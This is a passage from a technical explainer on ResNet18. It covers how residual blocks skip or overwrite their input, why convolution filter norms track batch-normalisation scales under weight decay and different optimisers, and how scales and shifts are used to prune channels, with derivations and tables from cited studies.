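If the correlation in the real blocks falls in the middle of the shuffled range, arithmetic is enough to explain it. If it is clearly more negative, training has paired small scales with channels that would tend to skip anyway, such as those with strong inputs. If it is closer to zero than the shuffled values, training has tended to give larger scales to channels with larger inputs, which would partly hide the effect of γ. In that case, ranking channels by γ alone could mislead.

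Shuffling the scales (γ) while leaving the shifts (β) in place could create combinations that training would never produce, such as a tiny scale with a very negative shift. A second version of the test could move each channel's γ and β together. If both versions gave the same result, unrealistic combinations would be an unlikely explanation for it.

### Overwriting by inhibition

Small weights may explain how an input gets through a block, but they don't explain how a block overwrites its input. Longon looked for inhibition, in which the block subtracts whenever the input's feature is present. The comparison was between overwriting channels (M below 1) and skipping channels (M above 1) in the same three blocks.

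One test is whether the input's preferred image makes B negative in overwriting channels, as it should if they work by inhibition. B is negative in many channels, and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 it is significantly lower in overwriting channels than in skipping ones. But B is also negative in many skipping channels, so Longon is cautious about drawing a conclusion.

The other test uses photographs. For each channel, Longon computed the Spearman correlation between I and B across all the ImageNet validation images to which the input responds positively.

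| Evidence for inhibition in overwriting channels | Block 1.1 | Block 2.1 | Block 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is lower for the input's preferred image | No | Yes | Yes |
| B falls more as I rises, over photographs | No | No | Yes |

The test with preferred images has the same weakness as the correlation with γ. The block's response to the input's image is part of the numerator of M, so a more negative response lowers M by definition. Channels with very negative responses would tend to fall into the overwriting group even without any systematic use of inhibition.

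The test with photographs is much less susceptible to this. A rank correlation between I and B stays the same if B is multiplied by any positive number or shifted by any constant, so neither the size of γ nor the value of β can affect it. The test also uses artificial images only to sort the channels into two groups. The result in block 3.1 is therefore the best evidence that some overwriting involves subtraction, although it comes from one block out of three.

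Longon finds the results too conflicting to conclude that the network erases features through inhibition, and suggests that larger weights may contribute more to the erasing. Size and inhibition can also act together. Only a block with a large relative scale can cancel its input, so the correlation between I and B would be worth examining specifically in such channels. Longon instead proposes checking whether the features with negative weights in a block's last convolution resemble the features that drive the input. That check has to account for the sign of γ, because a negative γ turns an inhibiting weight into an exciting one.

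### How stable are the mix ratios?

Longon published two lists of channels a year apart, which give a rough idea of how much re-optimising the images changes M.

Both studies search for scale-invariant channels, in which the input contains a small version of a feature and the block adds a large one. The 2024 study required that a channel's M be between 2/3 and 3/2, that enlarging the input's preferred image increase the block's response, and that shrinking the block's preferred image increase the input's response. It then repeated the search, replacing the optimised images with the nine photographs that excite each neuron most. It lists 23 channels that passed both searches.

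The 2025 study dropped the condition about shrinking and kept the other two. If the optimisation gave the same result every time, all 23 channels should have passed again. According to the lists in Longon's 2025 paper and its supplement, only 14 did:

| Block | Passed both searches in 2024 | Of these, passed again in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3.1 | 9 | 7 |

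The nine channels that dropped out must have failed on M or on the response to enlargement, but the lists don't show which. They include channel 25 of block 3.1, one of three used in the 2024 study to illustrate scale invariance. Channel 25 of block 1.1 shows more directly that M itself can change. It is the 2024 study's example of a skip, but in 2025 it was among the channels that passed, so its M was between 2/3 and 3/2, the range for a mixture. Longon notes in the later paper that results may vary because of the randomness in feature visualisation.

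Random errors in M would normally weaken its correlation with weight size, so the true relation in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 could be stronger than the measured one. Averaging M over several runs would be a simple way to reduce these errors. They matter more when judging a single channel, and one run is not enough to label a channel as a skip. Anyone testing whether a particular small γ goes with skipping should first check that the channel's M is reproducible.

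A more basic limitation is that optimised images measure the extremes of a channel's behaviour. With a relative scale of 0.4, the sum follows the input closely on ordinary photographs. But if the block's best image reaches ten standard deviations, the block adds four times the input's standard deviation, as much as a strong input would. M could then be below 1 in a channel that passes its input through nearly all the time. Longon's search for scale invariance used a natural-image version of M, which would better reflect ordinary behaviour, but the weight analysis uses only optimised images. The nine photographs that excite a channel most are also extreme cases, though they are the kind of image the network was trained to recognise.

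### What later work adds

The 2025 study doesn't repeat the comparison of M with weight magnitudes. Its two conditions select 6 channels in block 1.1 (about 9% of the block's channels), 2 in block 2.0 (about 2%), 23 in block 2.1 (about 18%) and 46 in block 3.1 (about 18%). All of these channels mix by definition, since one of the conditions is an M near 1. Longon doesn't report whether their scales or filters are of intermediate size, as the earlier finding would predict. Anyone with the list of channels and the network's file could check this in a few minutes.

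In the ablation experiment, removing the selected channels of blocks 2.1 and 3.1 did slightly more damage on enlarged images than removing random ones. This result is relevant to the purpose of mixing, and it gives some causal support to the idea that channels identified with the help of M do something distinctive. But the ablation replaced O, which removed the contributions of the input and the block together, so it can't show which of the two a channel depends on. To test whether small weights let an input skip, one would have to replace B alone, in channels with small and with large scales, and measure how much O changes on photographs.

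*SEIS* (2026) presents a method for measuring how a network's internal activity responds to transformed images. It reports that in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, invariance increases with depth, while equivariance, meaning that the activity changes predictably when the image does, decreases. This is compatible with Longon's 2025 search, which found no scale-invariant channels in blocks 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1, because Longon looked for only one way of producing invariance, the addition of a small and a large version of a feature in the same channel. Deep blocks could inherit invariance from earlier ones or produce it in other ways.

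As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the weight finding. The closest independent evidence that features use the bypass comes from *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), which compares the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features of a residual network. It measures how similar the activity on each path through a block is to the feature's final value. Simple features use the bypass, while complex ones build up gradually through both paths. This supports the general picture that some features skip while others mix. Longon left open why a feature skips, and this result suggests that simplicity may be one reason. But the comparison concerns features rather than individual channels, so it doesn't test whether the weights are smaller where a feature skips.

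*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines weights in a trained ResNet-50. It finds the input pattern that each convolution reading from the residual stream responds to most strongly, and compares these patterns between neighbouring blocks. Their similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, averages 0.59 and rises from 0.35 in the first group of blocks to 0.83 in the last. For the convolutions that write to the stream, the output patterns of neighbouring blocks have a similarity of 0.03, no more than expected by chance. Neighbouring blocks thus tend to read the same pattern and write unrelated ones. A pattern that several blocks in a row can read has probably survived the additions between them, even in the last group, where ResNet18's mix ratios suggest almost complete overwriting. But these results come from a different network, and they compare the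 directions of weights, which don't depend on how large the weights are.

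## Why would convolution weight size matter if normalisation cancels it?

A filter's size can matter because it depends on how the filter was trained. A channel with a small scale γ passes only a weak training signal back to its filter, while weight decay keeps shrinking the filter. Under plain gradient descent, the filter's norm then settles in proportion to √|γ|. Channels with smaller scales would therefore have smaller filters, even though filter size doesn't affect the channel's output. This may be why Longon found smaller filters in skipping channels, but the ResNet18 study did not test this explanation, and the relation holds only for some training methods.

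### The gradient that reaches a filter

The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased, calculated separately for each weight. At each training step, gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weights.

For a convolution followed by batch normalisation, the gradient has to pass backwards through the normalisation. Let d be the gradient for the normalised output y at one position, and let x̂ be the standardised value there. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi derive the gradient for the raw value x:

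gradient for x = (γ/σ) × [d − mean(d) − x̂ × mean(x̂d)]

The gradient for one weight is this quantity times the input that the weight multiplies, added up over all positions and images.

If d and the filter stay the same, the gradient is proportional to γ, because the layer multiplies by γ in the forward pass. If γ is 0.1, a change in the filter changes the output, and therefore the loss, a tenth as much as it would if γ were 1.

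If we picture the filter's weights as an arrow, the gradient is also at right angles to it, because lengthening the arrow doesn't change the output or the loss. A step at right angles to an arrow always makes it longer. For example, a filter with weights 3 and 4 has norm 5, and its gradient could be (0.4, −0.3), since 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. With a learning rate of 1, the new filter is (2.6, 4.3), which has norm 5.02.

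Finally, the gradient shrinks as the filter grows. Doubling the filter doubles σ, which halves the gradient, so the filter (6, 8) would have the gradient (0.2, −0.15). A step would then turn the filter only a quarter as far, because the step is half as long and the filter is twice as long. Van Laarhoven therefore defines the effective learning rate of a filter w as η/‖w‖². His derivation treats μ and σ as constants, which shows how the gradient depends on γ and the norm, but not that the gradient is perpendicular to the filter.

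### The balance between gradient and decay

If nothing opposed them, these perpendicular steps would lengthen the filter throughout training, and its direction would change more and more slowly. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, the first layer's weights grew enough to reduce its effective learning rate by a factor of ten in 50 passes through the training data. This means that the norm of those weights roughly tripled.

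Weight decay opposes this growth by reducing every weight by a small fraction, ηλ, at each step. The constant λ sets its strength. To find where the two effects balance, let g be the size of the gradient when the filter has norm 1. At norm ‖w‖ the gradient then has size g/‖w‖. Decay multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, and the gradient adds a perpendicular step of length ηg/‖w‖. By Pythagoras' theorem,

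new ‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖²

Since ηλ is tiny, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm. The norm stops changing when the gradient adds the same amount:

2ηλ‖w‖² = η²g²/‖w‖²

‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

If g is proportional to |γ| and all else is equal, ‖w‖ is therefore proportional to √|γ|. Van Laarhoven obtains the same relation by modelling the inputs and gradients as random numbers. The following values assume that η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and g is a quarter of |γ|:

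| γ | g | ‖w‖⁴ | ‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The channel with a quarter of the scale has half the filter norm.

Once the norm has settled, each step turns the filter by an angle of ηg/‖w‖², which equals √(2ηλ) regardless of γ. With the values above, this is about a quarter of a degree. A filter with a weak gradient shrinks until it turns as fast as the others.

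Kosson and colleagues tested this prediction by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a constant learning rate. The average rotation per step in the normalised layers settled at the predicted value early in a run of normal length. They also simulated a layer in which each neuron had its own fixed, random γ and the gradients were pure noise. The layer's average norm settled at the value given by the formula.

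Van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using many combinations of η and λ. When training had time to converge, the norm of the first layer's weights grew roughly as the fourth root of η/λ, as predicted for gradient descent with momentum. These experiments are good evidence for how the norm depends on η and λ. Van Laarhoven did not plot the norm of individual filters against γ, so the √|γ| relation follows from the formula but still needs to be measured directly.

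### A hypothesis for ResNet18

By this argument, a small last γ in ResNet18 makes a channel skip more because it weakens what the block adds. The small γ also weakens the gradient for the channel's filter in the second convolution, so the filter ends up smaller. Filter size would then correlate with the mix ratio M without influencing it.

"All else being equal" is a strong assumption here, for at least two reasons. One is that g also depends on what the filter detects, because the gradient contains the factor 1/σ, and two filters of the same norm can have very different σ. In the earlier example, the raw output of the filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation about 4.4 times smaller than that of the filter that adds them. With the same γ, this factor alone would make the subtracting filter's gradient 4.4 times as large and its settled norm about twice as large. So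 a filter could have a large norm because it detects something subtle.

The other reason is that g depends on d, the signal from later layers. In a ResNet18 block, d is zero wherever the sum I + B entering the final ReLU is negative. If that sum is rarely positive for a channel, the channel's filter receives little gradient even when γ is large.

Longon also used a slightly different measure from the one in the derivation: the mean absolute weight rather than the norm. The two usually rise together among filters with the same number of weights, but a filter dominated by a few large weights has a low mean relative to its norm. For example, filters with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have norm 2, but their mean absolute weights are 1 and 0.5.

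The hypothesis is easy to check in part, using only the network's file. If it is correct, plotting the logarithm of each filter's norm against the logarithm of its |γ| should give a slope of about 0.5 within a block, and the scatter around that line would show how much the other influences matter. A slope near zero would mean the filter correlation needs a different explanation.

### Other optimisers

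Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Most image networks are trained with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Kosson and colleagues find that momentum of strength α changes the balance to

‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ(1 − α))

With the common value α = 0.9, all the norms are 1.8 times as large, but they are still proportional to √|γ|.

Adaptive optimisers change the relation. Adam, the best known of them, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with weak gradients move about as far as those with strong ones. L2 regularisation and decoupled weight decay are equivalent in plain gradient descent, but they shrink the weights differently under Adam. L2 regularisation adds λw to the gradient before the division, while decoupled weight decay, used in the variant AdamW, shrinks the weights separately. Lion, another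 optimiser, keeps only the sign of an averaged gradient.

| Optimiser | Settled norm is proportional to | Norm if γ is a quarter as large |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Square root of \|γ\| | 50% |
| Adam with L2 regularisation | Cube root of \|γ\| | 63% |
| AdamW | Does not depend on γ | 100% |
| Lion with decoupled decay | Does not depend on γ | 100% |

With AdamW, a filter's norm settles at √(ηC/(2λ)), where C is the number of weights in the filter. All the filters in a layer have the same C, so their norms should end up about equal. Kosson and colleagues tracked two filters of a 20-layer residual network while training it on CIFAR-10 with AdamW at a constant learning rate. After an initial phase, the filters' norms matched the prediction.

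This suggests a stronger test of the hypothesis. In a ResNet18 trained with AdamW for long enough, the correlation between filter size and M should largely disappear, while the one between γ and M should remain.

### Learning rates and scales that change

The formula describes a steady state, which training may not reach. Filters in a layer typically start with similar norms because their initial weights are random numbers of similar size. Under plain gradient descent, the formula implies that ‖w‖⁴ moves halfway from its current value to its final value in about 0.17/(ηλ) steps. Suppose the filters with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1 both start at ‖w‖⁴ = 4. Halfway to their final ‖w‖⁴ values of 5 and 0.31, their norms are 1.46 and 1.21. The smaller norm is then 83% of the larger, compared with 50% at the steady state.

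With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, closing half the gap takes about 17,000 steps, or 1,700 with momentum of 0.9. But most recipes reduce the learning rate during training. At η = 0.001, closing half the gap takes about 170,000 steps even with momentum, or about 35 passes through ImageNet in batches of 256. If the learning rate falls this far before the filter sizes have settled, they will still partly reflect their initial values.

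A later reduction does less harm, because the values of ‖w‖⁴ all move towards their new targets by the same fraction at each step. The ratios between filters therefore stay the same as long as the ratios between their gradients do. But the absolute sizes lag behind their targets. When Kosson and colleagues trained a 20-layer network with a gradually falling learning rate, its weights shrank too slowly towards the end to keep up with the target.

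Changes in γ during training are more of a problem because they change the ratios. If a channel's γ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after the last reduction in the learning rate, its filter has little time to shrink and will stay roughly the size appropriate to 0.4. Filter size in a saved network may therefore reflect the average γ over an earlier part of training more than the final γ.

The steady state might also be unstable. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) solve a small regression model with normalisation exactly. They find that under a constant learning rate with weight decay, the model cannot stay at the balance point and repeatedly moves away and returns. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites earlier work by Lobacheva and colleagues, who saw periodic instabilities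 in networks whose output does not depend on the size of their weights. A saved file would record the weights at only one point in such a cycle. The steady average rotation in the ResNet-50 experiment suggests that this is not a large effect in ordinary image networks, but averaging over a layer could hide cycles in single filters.

### Filters that vanish without a sparsity penalty

Some training recipes drive many channels to zero, even without a penalty designed to remove them. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) reported this in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their main network has seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, and no skip connections. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its batch-normalisation scale, |γ|, was below 0.001 at the end of training.

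| Optimiser | Regularisation | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | L2, 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam | None | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam | L2, 0.001 | 83% | 13.1% | 76% | 39.0% |
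| Adam | Decoupled decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

Gradient descent produced inactive filters only at L2 strengths that also made the network clearly less accurate. Its best result on CIFAR-10 was an error of 10.5% with no inactive filters. Adam with L2 regularisation reached the same error with 70% of its filters inactive. Two other adaptive optimisers, Adadelta and Adagrad, also produced many inactive filters, but at different L2 strengths. With Adadelta, the share of inactive filters on CIFAR-10 jumped from 1% to 40% when the L2 strength doubled from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

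Mehta and colleagues attribute this to some channels being rarely active. When a ReLU directly follows the normalisation, a channel with positive γ is active only where its standardised value exceeds −β/γ. With γ = 0.25 and β = −0.5, it is active only for values more than two standard deviations above the mean. For all other values, the ReLU outputs zero and passes no gradient back, but regularisation still shrinks the weights at every step. In the later layer they examined closely, Adam learned only negative shifts, while gradient descent learned some positive ones, so more of Adam's channels were rarely active. L2 regularisation shrinks these channels' weights faster under Adam, because Adam divides the regularisation term by the typical size of the gradient, which is small in these channels.

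Several other results fit this account. Larger batches, which are more likely to contain an image that activates a rare channel, left fewer filters inactive. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the share of inactive filters fell from 63% with batches of 20 to 26% with batches of 120. Making the learning rate of γ ten times smaller reduced the share on CIFAR-100 from 47% to 33%. Harder tasks also left fewer filters inactive, perhaps because they required more channels. With 30 kinds of rendered object, the share was 70% on plain backgrounds and 57% on cluttered ones.

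On the full ImageNet, the seven-layer network had only 0.2% inactive filters with batches of 64 and none with batches of 256. VGG-16, a larger plain network, had 292 inactive filters out of 4,224, or about 7%. These results make it less likely that the same process removes many channels from an ImageNet-trained ResNet18, especially under gradient descent. The explanation also applies less directly to the last γ of a ResNet18 block, because the ReLU there acts on the sum of the block's contribution and the bypass. If the bypass keeps that sum positive, the block's contribution still receives a gradient even when it is small or negative.

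Mehta and colleagues measured γ and activity but not filter size. However, the gradient formula implies that a filter receives almost no gradient once its γ is near zero. If weight decay continues, the filter then shrinks towards zero too, even if its pattern was once useful. In *Revisiting Pre-training in Audio-Visual Learning*, Feng, Xia and Hu (2023) describe a related problem in a ResNet-18 trained on sound. First-layer filters whose normalisation parameters were below 10⁻⁴⁰ looked barely trained, and they attribute this to the factor γ in the gradient. Such a network is also harder to reuse for a new task because these filters can still hardly learn.

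### The training recipe as a confound

Two copies of the same architecture can therefore reach the same accuracy with very different weight magnitudes. A threshold such as "a norm below 0.5 means that the channel skips" would not carry over from one copy to another, because multiplying λ alone by 16 would halve every settled norm under gradient descent.

All channels in a ResNet18 block are trained with the same recipe, so the recipe alone can't explain why one channel has smaller filter weights than another. But it does determine whether, and how strongly, differences in γ show up in those weights. A correlation between weight size and function in one trained network therefore depends partly on the optimiser used.

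Comparisons between layers are also unreliable. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the weights of a small network's two normalised layers much more than those of its unnormalised output layer, under the same settings. Weight size also depends on the weight-decay schedule. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which studies an optimiser for weight matrices, the typical weight fell by about 60% from its peak when the weight-decay coefficient λ was constant, but stayed nearly constant when the decay weakened in step with the learning rate.

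In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) train language models with a rule that replaces weight decay and resets each weight matrix to its starting norm after every step. The total size of such a matrix therefore contains no information about training, although the sizes of its individual rows can still differ. They estimate that, for models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW with ordinary weight decay would need 20–30% more training data to reach the same loss as this rule combined with the optimiser Muon. They leave the normalisation scales free to change, because the size of these scales can affect what the network computes.

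## Does a scale near zero mean that a channel does nothing?

A channel whose scale γ is close to zero hardly varies from image to image, so it adds little information of its own. It may still affect the network, because its shift β leaves a constant that later layers may rely on. At the end of a residual block, the channel also carries whatever arrives through the skip connection. In networks trained in the ordinary way, channels with scales below 0.01 seem to be expendable, but there are few of them, and channels with scales around 0.05 can matter.

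### Training a scale to act as a switch

The idea that a small scale marks a useless channel comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, add a penalty on the scales to the training loss:

loss = error on the training images + λ × Σ|γ|

The sum runs over all the scales in the network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the method ranks all the channels by |γ|, removes a fixed percentage with the smallest values, and fine-tunes the remaining network by training it a little longer.

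An L1 penalty, which is proportional to a scale's absolute value, pulls the scale toward zero equally hard at any size, whereas the pull of ordinary weight decay weakens as the scale shrinks. Suppose that the error is lowest when one channel has γ = 0.5 and another has γ = 0.05, and that it rises by half the squared distance from these values. A penalty of 0.1 × |γ| moves the best values to 0.4 and exactly 0. A penalty of 0.05 × γ², which acts like weight decay, moves them to about 0.45 and 0.045. The L1 penalty therefore switches off the channel whose removal raises the error only slightly, while the squared penalty makes both scales a little smaller.

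Networks trained in this way can lose many channels without becoming less accurate:

| Network | Images | Channels removed | Parameters removed | Error of ordinary network | Error after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 88.5% | 6.34% | 6.20% |
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 65.2% | 6.11% | 5.65% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 35.2% | 5.42% | 5.27% |
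| VGG-A | ImageNet | 50% | 82.5% | 36.69% | 36.66% |

Fine-tuning lets the remaining channels compensate for the removed ones, so these results don't show that the removed channels did nothing. The penalty also created most of the small scales. Liu and colleagues found that the scales in a VGGNet were spread fairly evenly without the penalty, but almost all were close to zero with λ = 0.0001. In a network trained with the penalty, a small γ means that a larger one wouldn't have reduced the loss enough to offset the penalty. Ordinary training of ResNet18 doesn't include this penalty, so a small γ there doesn't have that meaning.

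Gradient steps tend to leave a scale close to zero rather than exactly zero. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) therefore adds a step called soft thresholding after each pass through the training data. This step reduces every |γ| by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that amount.

### The constant that remains

When γ is exactly zero, batch normalisation returns β at every position for every image. If a ReLU follows, the channel outputs β if β is positive and zero otherwise. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows how to remove such a channel without losing its constant.

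A channel with γ = 0 and β = 0.3 outputs 0.3 at every position. If a filter in the next convolution has nine weights for this channel and they add up to 2, the channel adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to that filter's raw output everywhere. The normalisation that follows subtracts a stored mean, so removing the channel and lowering that mean by 0.6 leaves the result unchanged. If no normalisation follows, adding 0.6 to the filter's bias compensates for the removal instead.

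The replacement is exact except at the edges of the grid. A 3×3 filter at an edge extends beyond the grid, where ResNet18 fills in zeros, so in a corner only four of the nine weights are multiplied by the constant. This affects about 7% of positions in a 56 × 56 grid but 49% in the 7 × 7 grids of ResNet18's last group. Ye and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to correct the difference.

The example also shows that the effect of removing a channel depends on how it is removed. Setting γ to zero replaces the channel's batch-normalisation output with its mean, β. Deleting the channel replaces its output with zero, so the filters in the next layer also lose the constant it contributed. If β is large, deleting the channel can reduce accuracy even when setting γ to zero does not.

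Ye and colleagues apply soft thresholding to the scales at every training step and then prune the channels that reach zero. They removed 61% of the parameters from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, and its error after fine-tuning was 25.4%, up from 23.6%. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removing 37% of the parameters reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%. They conclude that some loss is unavoidable once a network has few channels to spare.

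They also found that the scales of a trained network could take as long to reach zero as a new network takes to train. To speed this up in the ResNet-101, they multiplied the scales by 0.01 and the weights of the following convolutions by 100. If β shrinks by the same factor as the scales, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though a γ of 0.3 has become 0.003.

### Small scales after ordinary training

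Frankle and colleagues give the most direct evidence on networks trained without a sparsity penalty. They trained residual networks of many depths using gradient descent with momentum and ordinary weight decay. For comparison, they also trained only γ and β in the same networks, with every convolution frozen at its random starting weights.

| Network | What they trained | Mean γ | Standard deviation of γ | Scales below 0.01 in size |
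|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Everything | 0.27 | 0.21 | 4% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Only γ and β | 0.20 | 0.48 | 27% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | Everything | 0.14 | 0.14 | 5% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | Only γ and β | 0.05 | 0.26 | 33% |

Ordinary training leaves few scales very close to zero, but more than one would expect from the overall spread. In ResNet-110, 4% of the scales are between −0.01 and 0.01, whereas a bell curve with mean 0.27 and standard deviation 0.21 would have only about 1.7% of its values in that range. This suggests that ordinary training switches off a small number of channels. If 5% of the scales in ResNet18 were this small, that would be about 240 out of 4,800.

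To test whether these channels matter, Frankle and colleagues set every scale below 0.01 to zero at once. Accuracy didn't change with either kind of training. Because they left β in place, the result shows that the network doesn't need the variation in these channels, but not whether it needs their constants.

When Frankle and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.05, accuracy stayed close to its full value when all parameters were trained, except in the deepest and widest networks. Those networks also had the most scales below the threshold. The share was 3% in ResNet-14, where a scale of 0.05 is unusually small, and 48% in ResNet-866, where it is quite typical. They suggest that scales shrink with depth to keep the values in the network from growing out of control.

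They also counted the channels that a ReLU had effectively disabled, meaning that the output was zero more than 99% of the time. When all parameters were trained, at most 10% of channels were disabled on CIFAR-10 and at most 2% on ImageNet, where they tested ResNet-18 among other networks. When only γ and β were trained, 28% to 39% were disabled. They take the low figures as a sign that channels with small scales still play a role in networks where all parameters are trained.

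A channel with a small scale may do little even if it is active all the time, because its output can be almost constant. At the end of a block, the bypass can also keep the output above zero even if the block adds nothing. Setting scales below 0.05 to zero reduced accuracy in the deepest networks, which is better evidence that small scales can matter.

Mehta and colleagues found more than half of the filters inactive in some networks trained with Adam. Frankle and colleagues found less than 5% inactive, even with a threshold ten times as high, and suspect that the earlier result may not hold in general. Their own networks started with scales chosen at random between 0 and 1, whereas PyTorch starts them all at 1, so the share of inactive filters could be somewhat different in the torchvision copy of ResNet18.

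### The shift before a ReLU

When a channel feeds directly into a ReLU, its scale γ determines how much its values vary, and its shift β determines how much of that variation passes through the ReLU. In *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks*, Kang and Han (2020) criticise Network Slimming for ignoring β. They argue that a channel with a large scale is safe to remove if nearly all its values are negative, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

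Suppose that the standardised value z follows a normal distribution. The normalised value is then β + |γ|z, and the channel is active when z is greater than −β/|γ|. Let t = β/|γ|, and write φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area under it up to a given point. The channel is active in a fraction Φ(t) of cases.

The average output has two parts. The shift contributes β whenever the channel is active, which gives βΦ(t). The varying part contributes |γ| times the integral of zφ(z) from −t upwards, and this integral is equal to φ(t). So the expected activation is

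E = βΦ(t) + |γ|φ(t)

Dividing E by Φ(t) gives the average over active cases only. Four invented channels show how differently these quantities can behave:

| Channel | γ | β | Share of time active | Expected activation | Average when active | Standard deviation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
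| Nearly constant | 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Nearly silent | 0.5 | −2 | 0.003% | 0.000004 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |

The nearly silent channel has the same scale as the typical one, but it is active only when its value is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The nearly constant channel has the same small scale as the weak one, but the largest average output. Deleting it would remove a value of about 1 from the next layer's input everywhere. Ye and colleagues first move this constant into the next layer's stored means, after which deleting the channel would remove only a variation of 0.05.

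Suteu and Guo (2022), in *Receding Neuron Importances for Structured Pruning*, plotted the scales (γ) and shifts (β) of PyTorch's pretrained VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Almost all the scales lie between 0 and 1, and many of the shifts are close to 0. Even a shift close to 0 can matter, because its effect depends on its size relative to γ. A shift of −0.2 is minor if γ is 0.5, but if γ is 0.1 it leaves the channel active only about 2% of the time.

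These percentages assume that the standardised values follow a bell curve. The rare-pattern filter described earlier has a standardised value of about 10 at 1% of positions. With γ = 0.5 and β = −2, the normalised value there is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The channel is therefore active at 1% of positions, over 300 times more often than it would be under a bell curve, and its output there is strong. It may be a very useful detector of a rare pattern.

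A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the standard deviation after it is at most |γ|, whatever the distribution. A channel with γ = 0.01 therefore varies little on average over the training images, though it could still respond to rare ones. The effect of a strongly negative β is less certain, because it doesn't guarantee that the channel is silent.

### Scores that use both parameters

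Kang and Han remove a channel if they estimate a high enough probability that its normalised value lies below a small threshold. During training, they penalise β + s|γ|, where s is a constant. This pushes the shift β down as well as shrinking the scale γ. As with Network Slimming, their rule is meant for networks trained to suit it.

Oh and colleagues (2021) wanted a score that works on ordinary trained networks, so in *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* they use the expected size of the activation under the bell-curve assumption. For a ReLU, they found that averaging over only the non-zero outputs works better, because the many zeros otherwise hide a channel that is rarely active but strong when it is.

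They tested the score by removing the same percentage of filters from every layer of a VGGNet-16 trained on CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning it afterwards. If the score is good, removing the lowest-ranked filters should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked should do a lot.

| Score | Accuracy without the lowest-ranked 20% | Accuracy without the highest-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | About 90% | About 20% |
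| Network Slimming | 80% | About 75% |
| Kang and Han | 40% | About 75% |

Using β clearly helps here, but how it is used also matters, because Kang and Han's rule includes β and still does worst on the low-ranked filters. The test may be unfair to the two older methods because both have their own training penalties.

The success of the new score doesn't mean that the channels it ranks highest carry the most information. It would rank the nearly constant channel first in the table of invented channels, which is sensible if removing a filter also removes its constant, as deletion does. The standard deviation after the ReLU would be a better guide to how much information about the image a channel carries to later layers, and it would rank the typical channel first.

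Fine-tuning removes most of the advantage. Oh and colleagues pruned a MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on ImageNet at two different percentages:

| How they chose the filters | Accuracy, lighter pruning | Accuracy, heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score from γ and β | 71.59% | 69.65% |
| Smallest filter weights | 71.50% | 69.53% |
| At random | 71.37% | 69.35% |
| Highest score from γ and β | 70.64% | 68.30% |

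After fine-tuning, networks pruned by the score are only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than networks pruned at random. Good accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the removed channels did nothing. Accuracy is low after removing the highest-ranked filters, which shows that the score does identify some filters that are hard to replace.

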